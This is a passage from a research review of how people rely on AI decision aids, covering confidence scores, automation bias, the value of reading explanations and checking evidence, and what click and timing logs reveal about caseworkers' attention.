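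The cadets' sensitivity to what they had read was reasonable, but it couldn't help them in this task because the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right. The adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, and respondents had little chance to discover this because they received feedback only in the practice rounds.

These switch rates are also uncertain. The paper's text gives overall rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, while its tables give 14% and 23% of tasks with advice. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and including the tasks without advice would lower the tables' rates only to about 12% and 20%. Cadets switched much less than the public in both sets of figures, but only the text compares high and low confidence. The finding that cadets switched nearly twice as often in the high-confidence condition is therefore safer to use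 than the percentages.

The same caution applies to the paper's rates of automation bias (3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public). Kahn and colleagues say these rates cover easier tasks in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the cadets' rate is based on 516 tasks, and they would have received AI advice of any kind on about 519 easier tasks (half of 2,360 tasks, multiplied by 44%), so the 516 probably include tasks where the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, the reported rates of algorithm aversion, about 45% in both groups, include people who kept an answer that was already right. A separate regression, limited to easier tasks with wrong AI advice, estimates automation bias at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

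### Feedback and overconfident scores

People can learn to distrust a confidence score if they find out how often the system is wrong. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), participants each answered 30 questions. For each question, they gave an initial judgment, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI.

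Thirty people answered science questions with a calibrated assistant, another 30 did so with an overconfident assistant, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients with a calibrated assistant. Both kinds of assistant displayed confidence scores between 50% and 95%, but the calibrated kind was right 71% of the time and the overconfident kind 64%. The formula behind the overconfident assistant implies that when it displayed 95% confidence, it was right only about 80% of the time.

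When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer more often if they had reported higher trust after the previous question, with correlations between trust and switch rate of 0.80 to 0.95. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Low trust was most common among people using the overconfident assistant.

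The correlations are so high partly because Srinivasan and Thomason calculated them from averages at each level of trust, which removes the variation between individual decisions. They also pooled the participants, so the correlations may partly reflect that more trusting people switch more, and not only that each person switches more as their trust grows. They grouped decisions by trust rather than by displayed score, so the results don't show whether people overrode low scores more often than high ones.

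The experiment suggests why an operator's slope might change over time. Someone who has just seen a recommendation scored at 95% turn out to be wrong may discount the next one. In the benefits office this would happen slowly, if at all, because caseworkers seldom learn which recommendations were wrong, so they could go on trusting an overconfident score for years.

### Scores that quiz players ignored

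In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players, who competed in teams with 16 AI systems as possible teammates. On collaborative questions, the human players agreed on an initial answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted why players revised their answers. Players followed agreement between the AI systems in 54.8% of revisions, relied on their own knowledge in 35.0%, and cited a confidence score in 2.2%. This method could miss cases where a confidence score influenced a player who didn't mention it.

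Ignoring the scores was sensible, because when players and AI disagreed, the few revisions based on the AI's confidence were right 52.3% of the time, little better than chance. Revisions based on players' own knowledge were right 92.4% of the time. Different people had built the 16 systems, so a score of 90% from one didn't mean the same as 90% from another. For example, when a question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one system wrongly answered carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

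The teams also became better at using the AI. When the two systems disagreed and one was right, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% initially to 75.0% as the tournament went on. They learned to judge the answers even though the scores were little help. In a benefits office that switches between models, careful staff could likewise respond much the same way to high and low scores.

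### The operator's own confidence

People's confidence in their own answer can affect their decision more than the system's score does. When the quiz teams had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had, they adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of those cases. Agreement from an AI could also make a team more likely to keep a wrong answer. When one system agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

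*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found a similar effect with visual puzzles. For each one-step rise in people's confidence in their own answer, the odds that they adopted a conflicting answer fell by 42% (odds ratio 0.58).

The effect of an operator's own confidence can hide their response to the displayed score. People and AI systems often find the same cases hard, so the operator may feel least sure when the score is low. Suppose a caseworker's own confidence is two steps lower on those cases. If the puzzle result applied in the office, the odds of giving way to the system in a disagreement would be about three times as high (1/0.58²). That could cancel out the extra caution the low score should produce, leaving similar override rates in the log at high and low scores. To detect this, the office would have to record the caseworker's initial judgment and how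 sure they were of it.

### Drug alerts sorted by severity

Hospital prescribing software that sorts its alerts by severity provides a comparison from everyday work. Unlike confidence, which is how likely an alert is to be right for this patient, severity is how much harm the drug combination could do. In the rule for when to override, severity changes how bad it is to override a correct alert compared with following a wrong one. A careful doctor should still override severe alerts less often than mild ones, other things being equal.

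Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals whose software checked for dangerous drug combinations. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that sorted alerts by severity and 34% at the one that didn't. This difference is much larger than in any of the experiments. But doctors would also accept 100% of alerts if the software blocked each order until they changed it, so the figure shows good judgment only if they were free to refuse. The two hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

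Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts this result with a study of electronic prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than other alerts. They were especially likely to override an alert if the patient had taken the drug before, which severity labels don't reflect.

### Evidence about overrides and evidence about trust

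An experiment can show whether people override high-confidence and low-confidence recommendations at equal rates only if it varies confidence from case to case and records whether people accept each recommendation. Several of the experiments did only part of this.

| Experiment | What "confidence" described | Did it predict errors? | What the results bear on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The case | Yes | Reliance at different scores |
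| Tatasciore and colleagues | The case | Yes | Override rates at 60% and 90% |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | The case | Unclear | Mainly ratings of trust and agreement |
| Gor and colleagues | The case | Barely, in disagreements | Reasons for changing an answer |
| Kahn and colleagues | The adviser's testing | No | Trust in an adviser, measured by switching |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | The case | Yes, but one assistant overstated it | Effect of trust on switching |

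The results disagree in large part because the experiments differed in what confidence described and in whether it predicted errors. Expertise probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. The students in the vehicle experiment could check every recommendation against the map, and the quiz players knew their subject well, so both groups needed a confidence score less than someone with no other evidence would.

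Workload matters too. When the aid was less confident, the students took about 1.7 seconds longer on average to make correct decisions, and they rated those missions as more demanding. A caseworker with a daily quota may notice a low score but have no time to act on it. The format of the score seems less important, because Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from any of the three formats they tested, but their task involved only simple judgments about coloured dots.

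Of these experiments, the one with vehicles is the most relevant to equal override rates. Even the students who saw no labels should have had two override rates about 18 points apart, unlike a caseworker who overrides calibrated recommendations equally often at 60% and 90% confidence.

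## Does consulting explanations or evidence before accepting help people catch errors?

People who check the evidence behind a recommendation are more likely to catch its errors, but some still miss them. In two experiments with a simulated spacecraft, about half of the participants who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the information needed to recognize the error. Reading the system's own explanation is a weaker safeguard, because the explanation may contain no sign of the error and can make wrong advice more convincing.

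### Measuring what an operator consulted

The explanation engagement rate in *Measuring What Matters* combines several kinds of use, and it can vary widely depending on which uses an analyst counts and when they happened.

Hugo, a hypothetical caseworker, accepts 200 recommendations in a month. Each claim requires three documents (a payslip, a bank statement and a tenancy agreement), and the filing system logs which ones he opens.

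| Measure | Calculation, for accepted cases | Hugo's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation opened at all | Cases with an opening at any time ÷ all cases | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Explanation opened before deciding | Cases with an opening before the decision ÷ all cases | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Time on screen | Median time the panel was open before the decision | 6 seconds |
| Necessary evidence viewed | Necessary documents opened before the decision ÷ all necessary documents | 300 of 600 (50%) |

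In 40 cases Hugo opened the panel only after he had accepted, perhaps to copy the reasons into a letter. Those openings can't have influenced his decisions. Excluding them requires a log that records when he opened the panel, not just whether he did.

Acceptances and overrides also need separate panel-opening rates. In the five-row log from the benefits office, the caseworker opened the panel on both cases they overrode and on none of the three they accepted, for an overall rate of two in five. Someone who opens the panel only to help justify an override can have a respectable overall rate without ever consulting it before agreeing.

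Time on screen is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how long an explanation takes to read. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, two clinicians who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP explanation, a common format that shows how much each factor pushed a prediction up or down, and over 30 seconds on another format. Talking slows people down, and two people are a small sample, but Hugo's six seconds probably allowed only a glance at a few lines. Total time per case is even harder to interpret. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimating the age of a pregnancy from scans took 17.2 seconds per image before the researchers added explanations and 19.6 seconds afterwards, which was not a significant difference. They may have skipped the explanations or taken them in quickly.

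Only the last measure in the table covers verification, and Hugo's 50% could reflect two different habits. He may have opened one or two documents in every case, and so never completed a check, or opened all three in half the cases and none in the rest. The office should also report the share of cases with a complete check. Someone also has to work out which documents would expose each kind of error, and that takes much more effort than counting clicks.

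### The spacecraft life-support experiments

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), psychologists in Berlin, designed a task that let them count this kind of checking. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes a simulated spacecraft life-support system that controlled oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When something broke, an alarm came on and an automated aid proposed a diagnosis. The operator had to identify the fault and order the right repair.

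To check the diagnosis, the operator clicked on a tank, a flow meter or a graph, and its reading appeared for ten seconds. Readings were otherwise hidden, so the log showed which evidence each person had called up. The researchers had worked out beforehand which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis. Simple faults needed two readings, harder ones needed three or four, and the hardest needed two readings plus two test actions on the system. Participants also had two side tasks, one of which was recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

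In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for several hours and passed a test on the faults. Fourteen then worked without the aid, while 42 used one of three versions of it. The researchers told these 42 that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check every diagnosis. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

While the aid was right, its users opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary evidence, ranging from 97.6% for the simplest faults to 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, people whose aid also carried out the repair usually opened the readings but tended to skip the test actions, which took more effort. Over time, participants opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. Manzey and colleagues regard this as efficient, since participants kept making the essential checks at the same rate.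 An analyst who counted every click would have seen a decline and might have suspected complacency.

When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 people using it followed it. Of the 14 people working without the aid, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it wasn't especially hard to identify. Seven of the 18 had skipped some necessary checks, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed. People who followed the wrong diagnosis and people who caught it did not differ significantly in the share of necessary evidence they opened.

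While the aid was right, the people who later caught its error and those who missed it spent about the same time on each reading. When the readings contradicted the diagnosis, those who caught the error slowed down, while the others kept the same pace. But the extra time may have been a result of noticing the error, since anyone who sees an unexpected number is likely to stop and think. The finding therefore doesn't show that making operators read more slowly would help them catch errors.

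### Looking but not seeing

The researchers ran a second experiment to find out why people who had opened all the evidence still followed wrong advice. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported it in 2010 in *Misuse of automation*. In the experiment, 88 students used the version of the aid that carried out repairs. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. The researchers then asked each student what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

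Eleven people followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much lower. The fourth couldn't recall how two readings compared, although the log showed that he had opened both. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason.

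Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". Skitka's two accounts of commission errors are that people skip the evidence or that they discount it, and these four people seem to have done neither. They checked the evidence without taking in the results, and their click records would look the same as a careful operator's.

This evidence comes from only four people and depends on their memory. They may have read the flow correctly and then misremembered it to fit the decision they had just made, as the pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues "remembered" cues that had never appeared. Ordinary forgetting is a less likely explanation, because only four of the 77 people who caught the error failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked. But a reading that exposes an error is easier to remember than one that seemed unremarkable.

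Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary evidence. An office that investigated only incomplete checks would have missed all 16. Complete checking still seems to reduce the risk. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments with the same kind of task, in which 21% to 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who followed it hadn't verified it properly, and only a minority of the people who had checked everything made the error.

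### What changes after an operator sees the system fail

Half of the 88 students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of their session. Two of those 44 (4.5%) followed its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 (20.4%) who had not seen the earlier error. The researchers' test gives a p-value below 0.03, but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.05. The observed effect is large and plausible, but the counts are too small to establish its true size.

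Students who had seen an early failure also checked more thoroughly. Among those who worked through 20 correct diagnoses before the final error, the group with an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings while the aid was right, compared with 92.0% for the group without one. Total checking time did not differ significantly between the groups, so an analyst with only the timings would probably have missed the difference. Trust in the aid recovered slowly as it kept giving correct diagnoses, but the more thorough checking continued.

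A long run of correct advice had less effect than the researchers expected. Of the people who had not seen an early failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that people grow steadily more careless as a system keeps being right. But the sessions lasted only a few hours, and carelessness might take months to develop.

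The benefits office couldn't count on its system's ordinary mistakes to have the same effect. In the simulation, the alarm stayed on after a wrong repair, so participants learned of the aid's error almost at once, whereas caseworkers seldom find out at all. Planted errors would give caseworkers that experience if the office told them afterwards which ones they had missed.

### Checking job applicants

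In a study of personnel selection, *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) found a link between the number of pages people opened and the quality of their choices. They asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to act as recruiters. A dashboard rated ten applicants for a job, and participants chose the best five, then did the same for a second job.

The dashboard made three mistakes in each task. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. The ratings were on the opening screen, but participants could discover the mistakes only by opening the applicants' profiles. The software recorded the time they spent, their clicks and the pages they visited.

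People who visited more of the detailed profile pages chose more of the right applicants, with a correlation of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. At 0.49, page visits account for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The correlations were weaker, at 0.18 and 0.22, for pages with a transcript of the applicant answering a chatbot's personality questions. Those pages were less useful for finding the mistakes, so the benefit of opening a page seems to depend on what it contains.

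These correlations don't show that opening pages improved anyone's choices. Conscientious participants may have opened more pages and also thought harder about what they read. The detailed pages also mixed facts about the applicant with charts of the dashboard's ratings of how well the applicant matched the job, so the visits included both checking the facts and reading the system's assessment.

In a more direct test within the experiment, Kupfer and colleagues warned a randomly chosen group that similar systems make errors and told them to check all the relevant information. For the first job, the warned group visited an average of 15.2 detailed pages, compared with 8.3 for the unwarned group. Yet they chose 4.4 of the five right applicants, not significantly more than the unwarned group's 4.1. For the second job, the warned group scored 4.4 and the unwarned group 4.5. The warned group nevertheless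 rated their own decisions more highly.

The warning may have had a small benefit that the experiment did not detect, since each group had only about 30 people and scores above four out of five left little room to improve. The researchers also excluded four participants for working unusually fast, and such people might have had the most to gain. Reminding another group of its legal responsibility for the decision did not make its members check significantly more or choose significantly better than people who received no reminder.

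### An instruction that most people missed

The evidence that people skim explanations is stronger than the evidence that skimming harms their decisions. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 283 online participants who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants studied a table of grades and personal details, made an initial prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw coloured highlights, a bar chart or a text showing how much each fact had counted towards the AI's suggestion.

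In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation. It told participants to choose the wrong answer, which contradicted both the student's data and the AI's suggestion. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% failed this one. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

Spillner and colleagues first concluded that almost nobody had taken the task seriously, but the other results made them doubt their own test. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterwards, and people who decided quickly did no worse than people who took their time:

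| Time spent on the final decision | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 66.8% |

The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case. Everyone who saw it had already given the right answer, and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. The researchers concluded that the test measured whether people read every explanation in detail, which most didn't, but not whether they were making an effort. Some participants may have read the instruction and ignored it, because following it meant giving an answer they knew was wrong.

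The table doesn't show that reading explanations is useless either. People probably spend longer on harder cases, which would lower the accuracy of slow answers even if the extra reading helped. They also spent about half as long on the final decision when the AI agreed with their initial judgment as when it disagreed. To measure the benefit of reading, researchers would have to randomly vary how much of the explanation people read on the same cases.

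### When skipping an explanation is reasonable

People may skip explanations because reading them isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of getting the answer right. On this account, an explanation should help people reject wrong advice only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

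They tested the idea with mazes. In their first experiment, 340 online participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only its answer, while the others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, people who saw the highlighted route accepted wrong answers about as often as people who didn't. The route reduced how often people accepted wrong answers only in the largest mazes, on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Solving a maze that large takes much more work than tracing a highlighted line. The researchers had expected the route to help in medium mazes too, so their account doesn't predict exactly where the benefit begins. In later experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the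 explanation was easier to check, and also when a correct answer earned them more money.

The mazes suited explanations unusually well. Every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, and the walls were on the same screen, so participants could check the route as they read it. The benefits office's panel, by contrast, would not show that the system had misread a payslip.

We can put the trade-off into a simple rule. Reading an explanation is worthwhile if

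chance the recommendation is wrong × chance that reading exposes the error × value of avoiding the error > cost of reading

Suppose the office values avoiding a wrong decision at two hours of staff time, or 7,200 seconds, and reading the panel takes 17 seconds. For a recommendation with 95% confidence, a panel that exposes one error in five is worth 5% × 20% × 7,200 = 72 seconds, so the caseworker should read it. If it exposes only one error in 100, it is worth 3.6 seconds, and the caseworker should skip it. If opening the payslip takes a minute and exposes half the errors, that check is worth 180 seconds. A caseworker who skips the less useful panel and opens the payslip instead is using the time well, even though explanation engagement is zero.

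Reading an explanation is also less useful when the operator already agrees with the recommendation. Suppose a caseworker studies the file first and decides correctly whether to approve a claim 80% of the time, the system is also right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Before the caseworker compares answers, the recommendation has a 20% chance of being wrong. If they agree, that chance falls to 4%/(64% + 4%), or about 6%. If they disagree, it rises to 50%, and the explanation is much more useful. Agreement reduces the chance of error less if both relied on the same false payslip.

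A careful caseworker could therefore open the explanation panel mainly when they disagree with a recommendation, and so rarely consult explanations while accepting most recommendations. *Measuring What Matters* treats this pattern as a warning sign. A caseworker who never forms an independent view would produce the same pattern, and only a record of initial judgments would distinguish the two.

### How explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

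Reading an explanation can also do harm. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, when the AI disagreed with a participant's initial judgment, the participant switched to its answer in 48% of cases if the AI was right and 34% if it was wrong, which shows some ability to tell good advice from bad.

People who had no experience with AI and read a text explanation switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73.3% of disagreements) as when it was right (76.7%). The text seems to have made the AI more persuasive without helping these people judge whether it was right. People who had used AI before and read the same kind of text switched less often, in 36.9% of disagreements when the AI was wrong and 51.1% when it was right.

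Comparisons between the kinds of explanation are less reliable. The odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with none, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 22. The researchers also tested the texts and bar charts in a later round, with a different version of the AI than they had used for highlights and no explanation. Some of the difference could come from the two versions getting different cases wrong.

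A likely reason for the effect is that this kind of explanation supports only one answer. If the panel gives "declared income above the limit" as the reason for a refusal, a caseworker may look for facts that fit it and overlook a deduction that would bring the income below the limit. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, add that people tend to find longer explanations more plausible. They reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without improving decisions, and can strengthen automation bias when the system's advice is wrong.

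One experiment in the review, by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, tested 92 radiologists reading breast X-rays. Heatmaps, which highlight suspicious areas, improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong. The radiologists probably concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest of the image. In other studies in the review, complex explanations overloaded people, and very simple ones were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. Changing the amount of detail is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

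In their review, Romeo and Conti recommend designs that make people check for themselves. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it or ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who received advice and explanations straight away, but they liked the system less. Vasconcelos and colleagues say the designs in this experiment also reduced reliance on correct advice, which would offset some of the benefit. Romeo and Conti also cite Kupfer and colleagues as evidence for the value of verification, but the warning in that study made people check more without detectably improving their choices.

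An explanation can also draw attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) used eye-tracking glasses to record where 16 hospital staff (12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses) looked while considering changes to a shift plan. An AI suggested six changes at a time, with or without a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing".

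When the suggestions came with reasons, the median share of viewing time people spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share they spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. They accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions when reasons were given and 4.44 when they were not, but the difference was not significant.

Part of the shift in attention must come from reading the extra words. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons also reduced the need to check the plan by eye. That would save time if the reasons covered everything a planner would check, but the reason "reduction of overstaffing" doesn't show whether the remaining staff have the right skills for the shift. The researchers didn't score whether people accepted the right suggestions, so the study can't show whether looking less at the plan did harm. An analyst who logged only the use of explanations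 would have counted the change as an improvement.

### How professionals use explanations at work

To judge whether Hugo's 40% is low, the office would need to know how often competent caseworkers open a similar panel before accepting. Studies of professionals provide only indirect evidence.

*CAIA in Practice* (2026), an evaluation of an AI tool for counsellors who advise clients in writing online, comes closest to a field log. Over 36 exchanges with clients, 31 counsellors opened the tool's panels 1,128 times. They opened suggestions about counselling methods 190 times and hypotheses about the case 178 times, but annotations only 36 times. These are counts of openings, not the share of decisions that followed one, and the panels offered ideas for a reply rather than reasons for a recommendation. Still, the same people can use one panel about five times as often as another. If the whole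 team in the benefits office rarely opens the explanation, the panel may be the problem.

Professionals may also rely on a simple display and ignore anything more detailed. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows the development of an AI system that estimates infants' risk of cerebral palsy. The developers were surprised that clinicians didn't ask for detailed explanations. The clinicians regularly examined a graph of the system's predictions for successive five-second periods. For one infant, the system predicted a 76% risk, but the clinicians considered the prediction and concluded that the risk was low. They could disagree with the system without a detailed explanation because they had their own assessment of the child.

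Experience seems to affect what people consult. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) includes screen recordings of 12 clinicians using a tool that predicts patients' risks. The senior clinicians moved along the patient's timeline to inspect particular measurements and compared past trends with current evidence, while the junior clinicians relied more on the tool's summary. The difference was statistically significant, but the recordings covered only three junior clinicians. If the pattern holds elsewhere, ranking staff by how often they use explanations could put the least experienced at the top.

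Screen design can also affect how often people open explanations. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, studied a tutoring program that gave students hints and could explain why it chose each hint. They chose students who scored low on conscientiousness and on enjoyment of demanding thinking. When the explanation was optional, seven of 16 students ever opened it.

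For another group, the program automatically opened the first page of the explanation with every hint. Eye tracking showed that most of these students looked at it for 5 to 40 seconds the first few times, but for only about 1 to 5 seconds from the fourth time on. The opening rate, the simplest measure of explanation use, stayed at 100% while the students' attention fell.

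## Can attention be inferred from clicks and response times?

Response times seem harder to fake than clicks. A caseworker can leave a panel open without reading it, as students did in the tutoring program. But nobody can read three documents in four seconds, so very short times can rule out some kinds of checking. They are much weaker evidence that the operator wasn't paying attention, because people also decide quickly when a case is easy or when they already know it.

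### From a fast decision to an inattentive one

An auditor who sees a four-second approval wants to know how likely it is that the caseworker was inattentive. This is easy to confuse with how often inattentive caseworkers approve cases quickly.

Suppose a caseworker is inattentive in 30% of reviews. Of these reviews, 90% take under five seconds, compared with 30% of attentive ones. Out of 1,000 reviews, 270 are fast and inattentive, and 210 are fast and attentive, so

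P(inattentive if fast) = 270/(270 + 210) = 56%

Although nearly all the inattentive reviews are fast, 44% of the fast reviews are attentive. If the caseworker were inattentive in only 5% of reviews, 14% of the fast reviews would be inattentive. The log contains none of the three numbers used in this calculation, so the auditor has to measure them some other way or guess.

The answer also depends on how many cases are easy. Suppose an attentive caseworker takes under five seconds on 55% of easy cases and 5% of hard ones. If half the cases are easy, the caseworker takes under five seconds on 30% of all cases, the figure used above.

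| Share of cases that are easy | Share of all reviews that are fast | Chance that a fast review is inattentive |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37.5% | 72% |
| 50% | 48% | 56% |
| 80% | 58.5% | 46% |

The caseworker is inattentive equally often in all three rows. If the office ranked staff by their share of fast reviews, the person with the easiest cases would look worst, even though that person's fast reviews are the least likely to come from inattention.

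Separating cases by difficulty helps, because on the same assumptions a fast review has a 41% chance of being inattentive if the case is easy and 89% if it is hard. The office would need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the caseworker's own speed, such as how long colleagues take over similar claims. It would also have to allow for the caseworker's experience. If an expert finishes 60% of attentive reviews in under five seconds, the chance that one of that expert's fast reviews is inattentive drops from 56% to 39%.

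### Reaction times and mental processes

Psychologists have argued for years over a similar inference, from how fast a choice is made to the kind of thinking behind it. *Rethinking fast and slow* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2016) describes a distinction many of them make between automatic thinking, which a stimulus triggers by itself, and deliberate thinking, which uses working memory. Automatic thinking is faster, so some researchers have concluded that fast choices must be automatic. *Fairness is intuitive* (Myrseth and Wollbrant, 2016) calls this a fallacy, because even if all automatic choices are fast, other choices can be fast too.

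*Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) showed that inferences from response times can go badly wrong. In one experiment, 175 students each had 40 units of money and decided how many to contribute to their group of four. Each student made this decision three times, with every unit contributed giving each member of the group 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units.

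At 0.3, when contributing was expensive, the faster half of the students contributed 14% of their money and the slower half contributed 38%. At 0.9, when contributing was cheap, the faster half contributed more than the slower half, 70% of their money compared with 58%. If speed were a sign of instinct, the same students would be instinctively selfish in one version of the game and instinctively generous in the other.

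Krajbich and colleagues have a simpler explanation: people choose quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when the options seem about equally good. In another of their experiments, 25 people chose between selfish and generous ways of splitting money. They chose the selfish option 64% of the time, typically taking 2.8 seconds to choose it and 3.1 seconds to choose the generous one. Once the researchers allowed for how strongly each person preferred one option, selfish and generous choices took equally long.

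In these experiments, people's uncommon choices took longer than their common ones. A caseworker who accepts 95% of recommendations will therefore probably accept faster than they override, even if they think just as carefully in both cases. Typing a reason for the override widens the gap. An auditor should expect quick acceptances and slow overrides from almost anyone.

Agreement with the system also shortens a review. *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* reports an experiment in which people answered reasoning problems and then reconsidered. They spent an average of 18.8 seconds rethinking answers they then changed and 12.2 seconds on answers they kept, and they spent less time when they were surer of their first answer. A caseworker who has studied a claim has little left to think about when the system's recommendation matches their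 own view.

This critique is about relative speed, so it doesn't rule out every use of timings. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review of research methods, notes that the faster of two responses may still be slow enough for deliberation. But a response can also be too fast for a particular task, whatever the person was thinking. An auditor who knows how long a document takes to read can therefore identify responses made too quickly for the operator to have read it.

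### What the timestamps miss

A log may also be wrong about how long the review took, or about what the operator did in that time.

| What happened | What the log shows | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation panel opened by default | The panel opened on every case | Careless work looks careful |
| The caseworker went to lunch with a case on screen | A 40-minute review | Careless work looks careful |
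| The caseworker clicked through every document because a rule required it | A complete check | Careless work looks careful |
| The caseworker read the file on paper or on another screen | A review of a few seconds | Careful work looks careless |
| The caseworker discussed the claim with a colleague beforehand | A review of a few seconds | Careful work looks careless |
| The caseworker approved 50 claims at once | 50 decisions at the same moment | Either |

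The office can recover some of the missing time by matching the decision log with the filing system's log, but not the time spent on paper documents or in conversation.

Batch approval is harder to interpret because the figures depend on when the clock starts. Suppose Ines spends an hour reading 50 short claims, ticks all of them and clicks "approve" once. If the software times each case from the previous decision, the log contains one review of an hour and 49 of zero seconds. The mean is 72 seconds, which is correct, but the median is zero. If the clock starts only when the confirmation screen appears, the mean is close to zero as well, and Ines's times look the same as those of someone who ticked all 50 claims without reading them.

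### Checking logs against direct observation

Hospitals have the most experience with this kind of data. US privacy rules require electronic health record systems to keep audit logs, which researchers use to study how doctors spend their time. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* explains that clinicians and researchers have to interpret these logs and verify that their conclusions match real behaviour. The best check is a time-and-motion study, in which an observer follows people at work and records what they do and when.

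Researchers often leave out the details a reader would need to judge their timings. The review *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* found 58 articles that measured how long people actively used the records. Only 34 explained how they had defined active use or cited an explanation. One definition, from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health record software, uses a five-second threshold for inactivity.

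That threshold greatly affects measured reading time. If a doctor spends a minute on a long letter and touches the mouse every ten seconds, a five-second rule would miss at least half of that minute, while a 15-second rule would miss none of it. Someone who reads attentively without scrolling could appear to have spent hardly any time on the letter.

*Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared an audit log with direct observation of 101 patient visits. For physician logins, which could be compared in 76 visits, the average difference between observed and logged times was −0.2 (standard deviation 1.5). For the end of check-in, it was 1.0 (standard deviation 2.9). These figures are presumably in minutes. This agreement is close enough to measure how long an appointment lasts, but far too loose to validate a five-second threshold. Some of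 the spread may come from the observers, who noted the times by hand.

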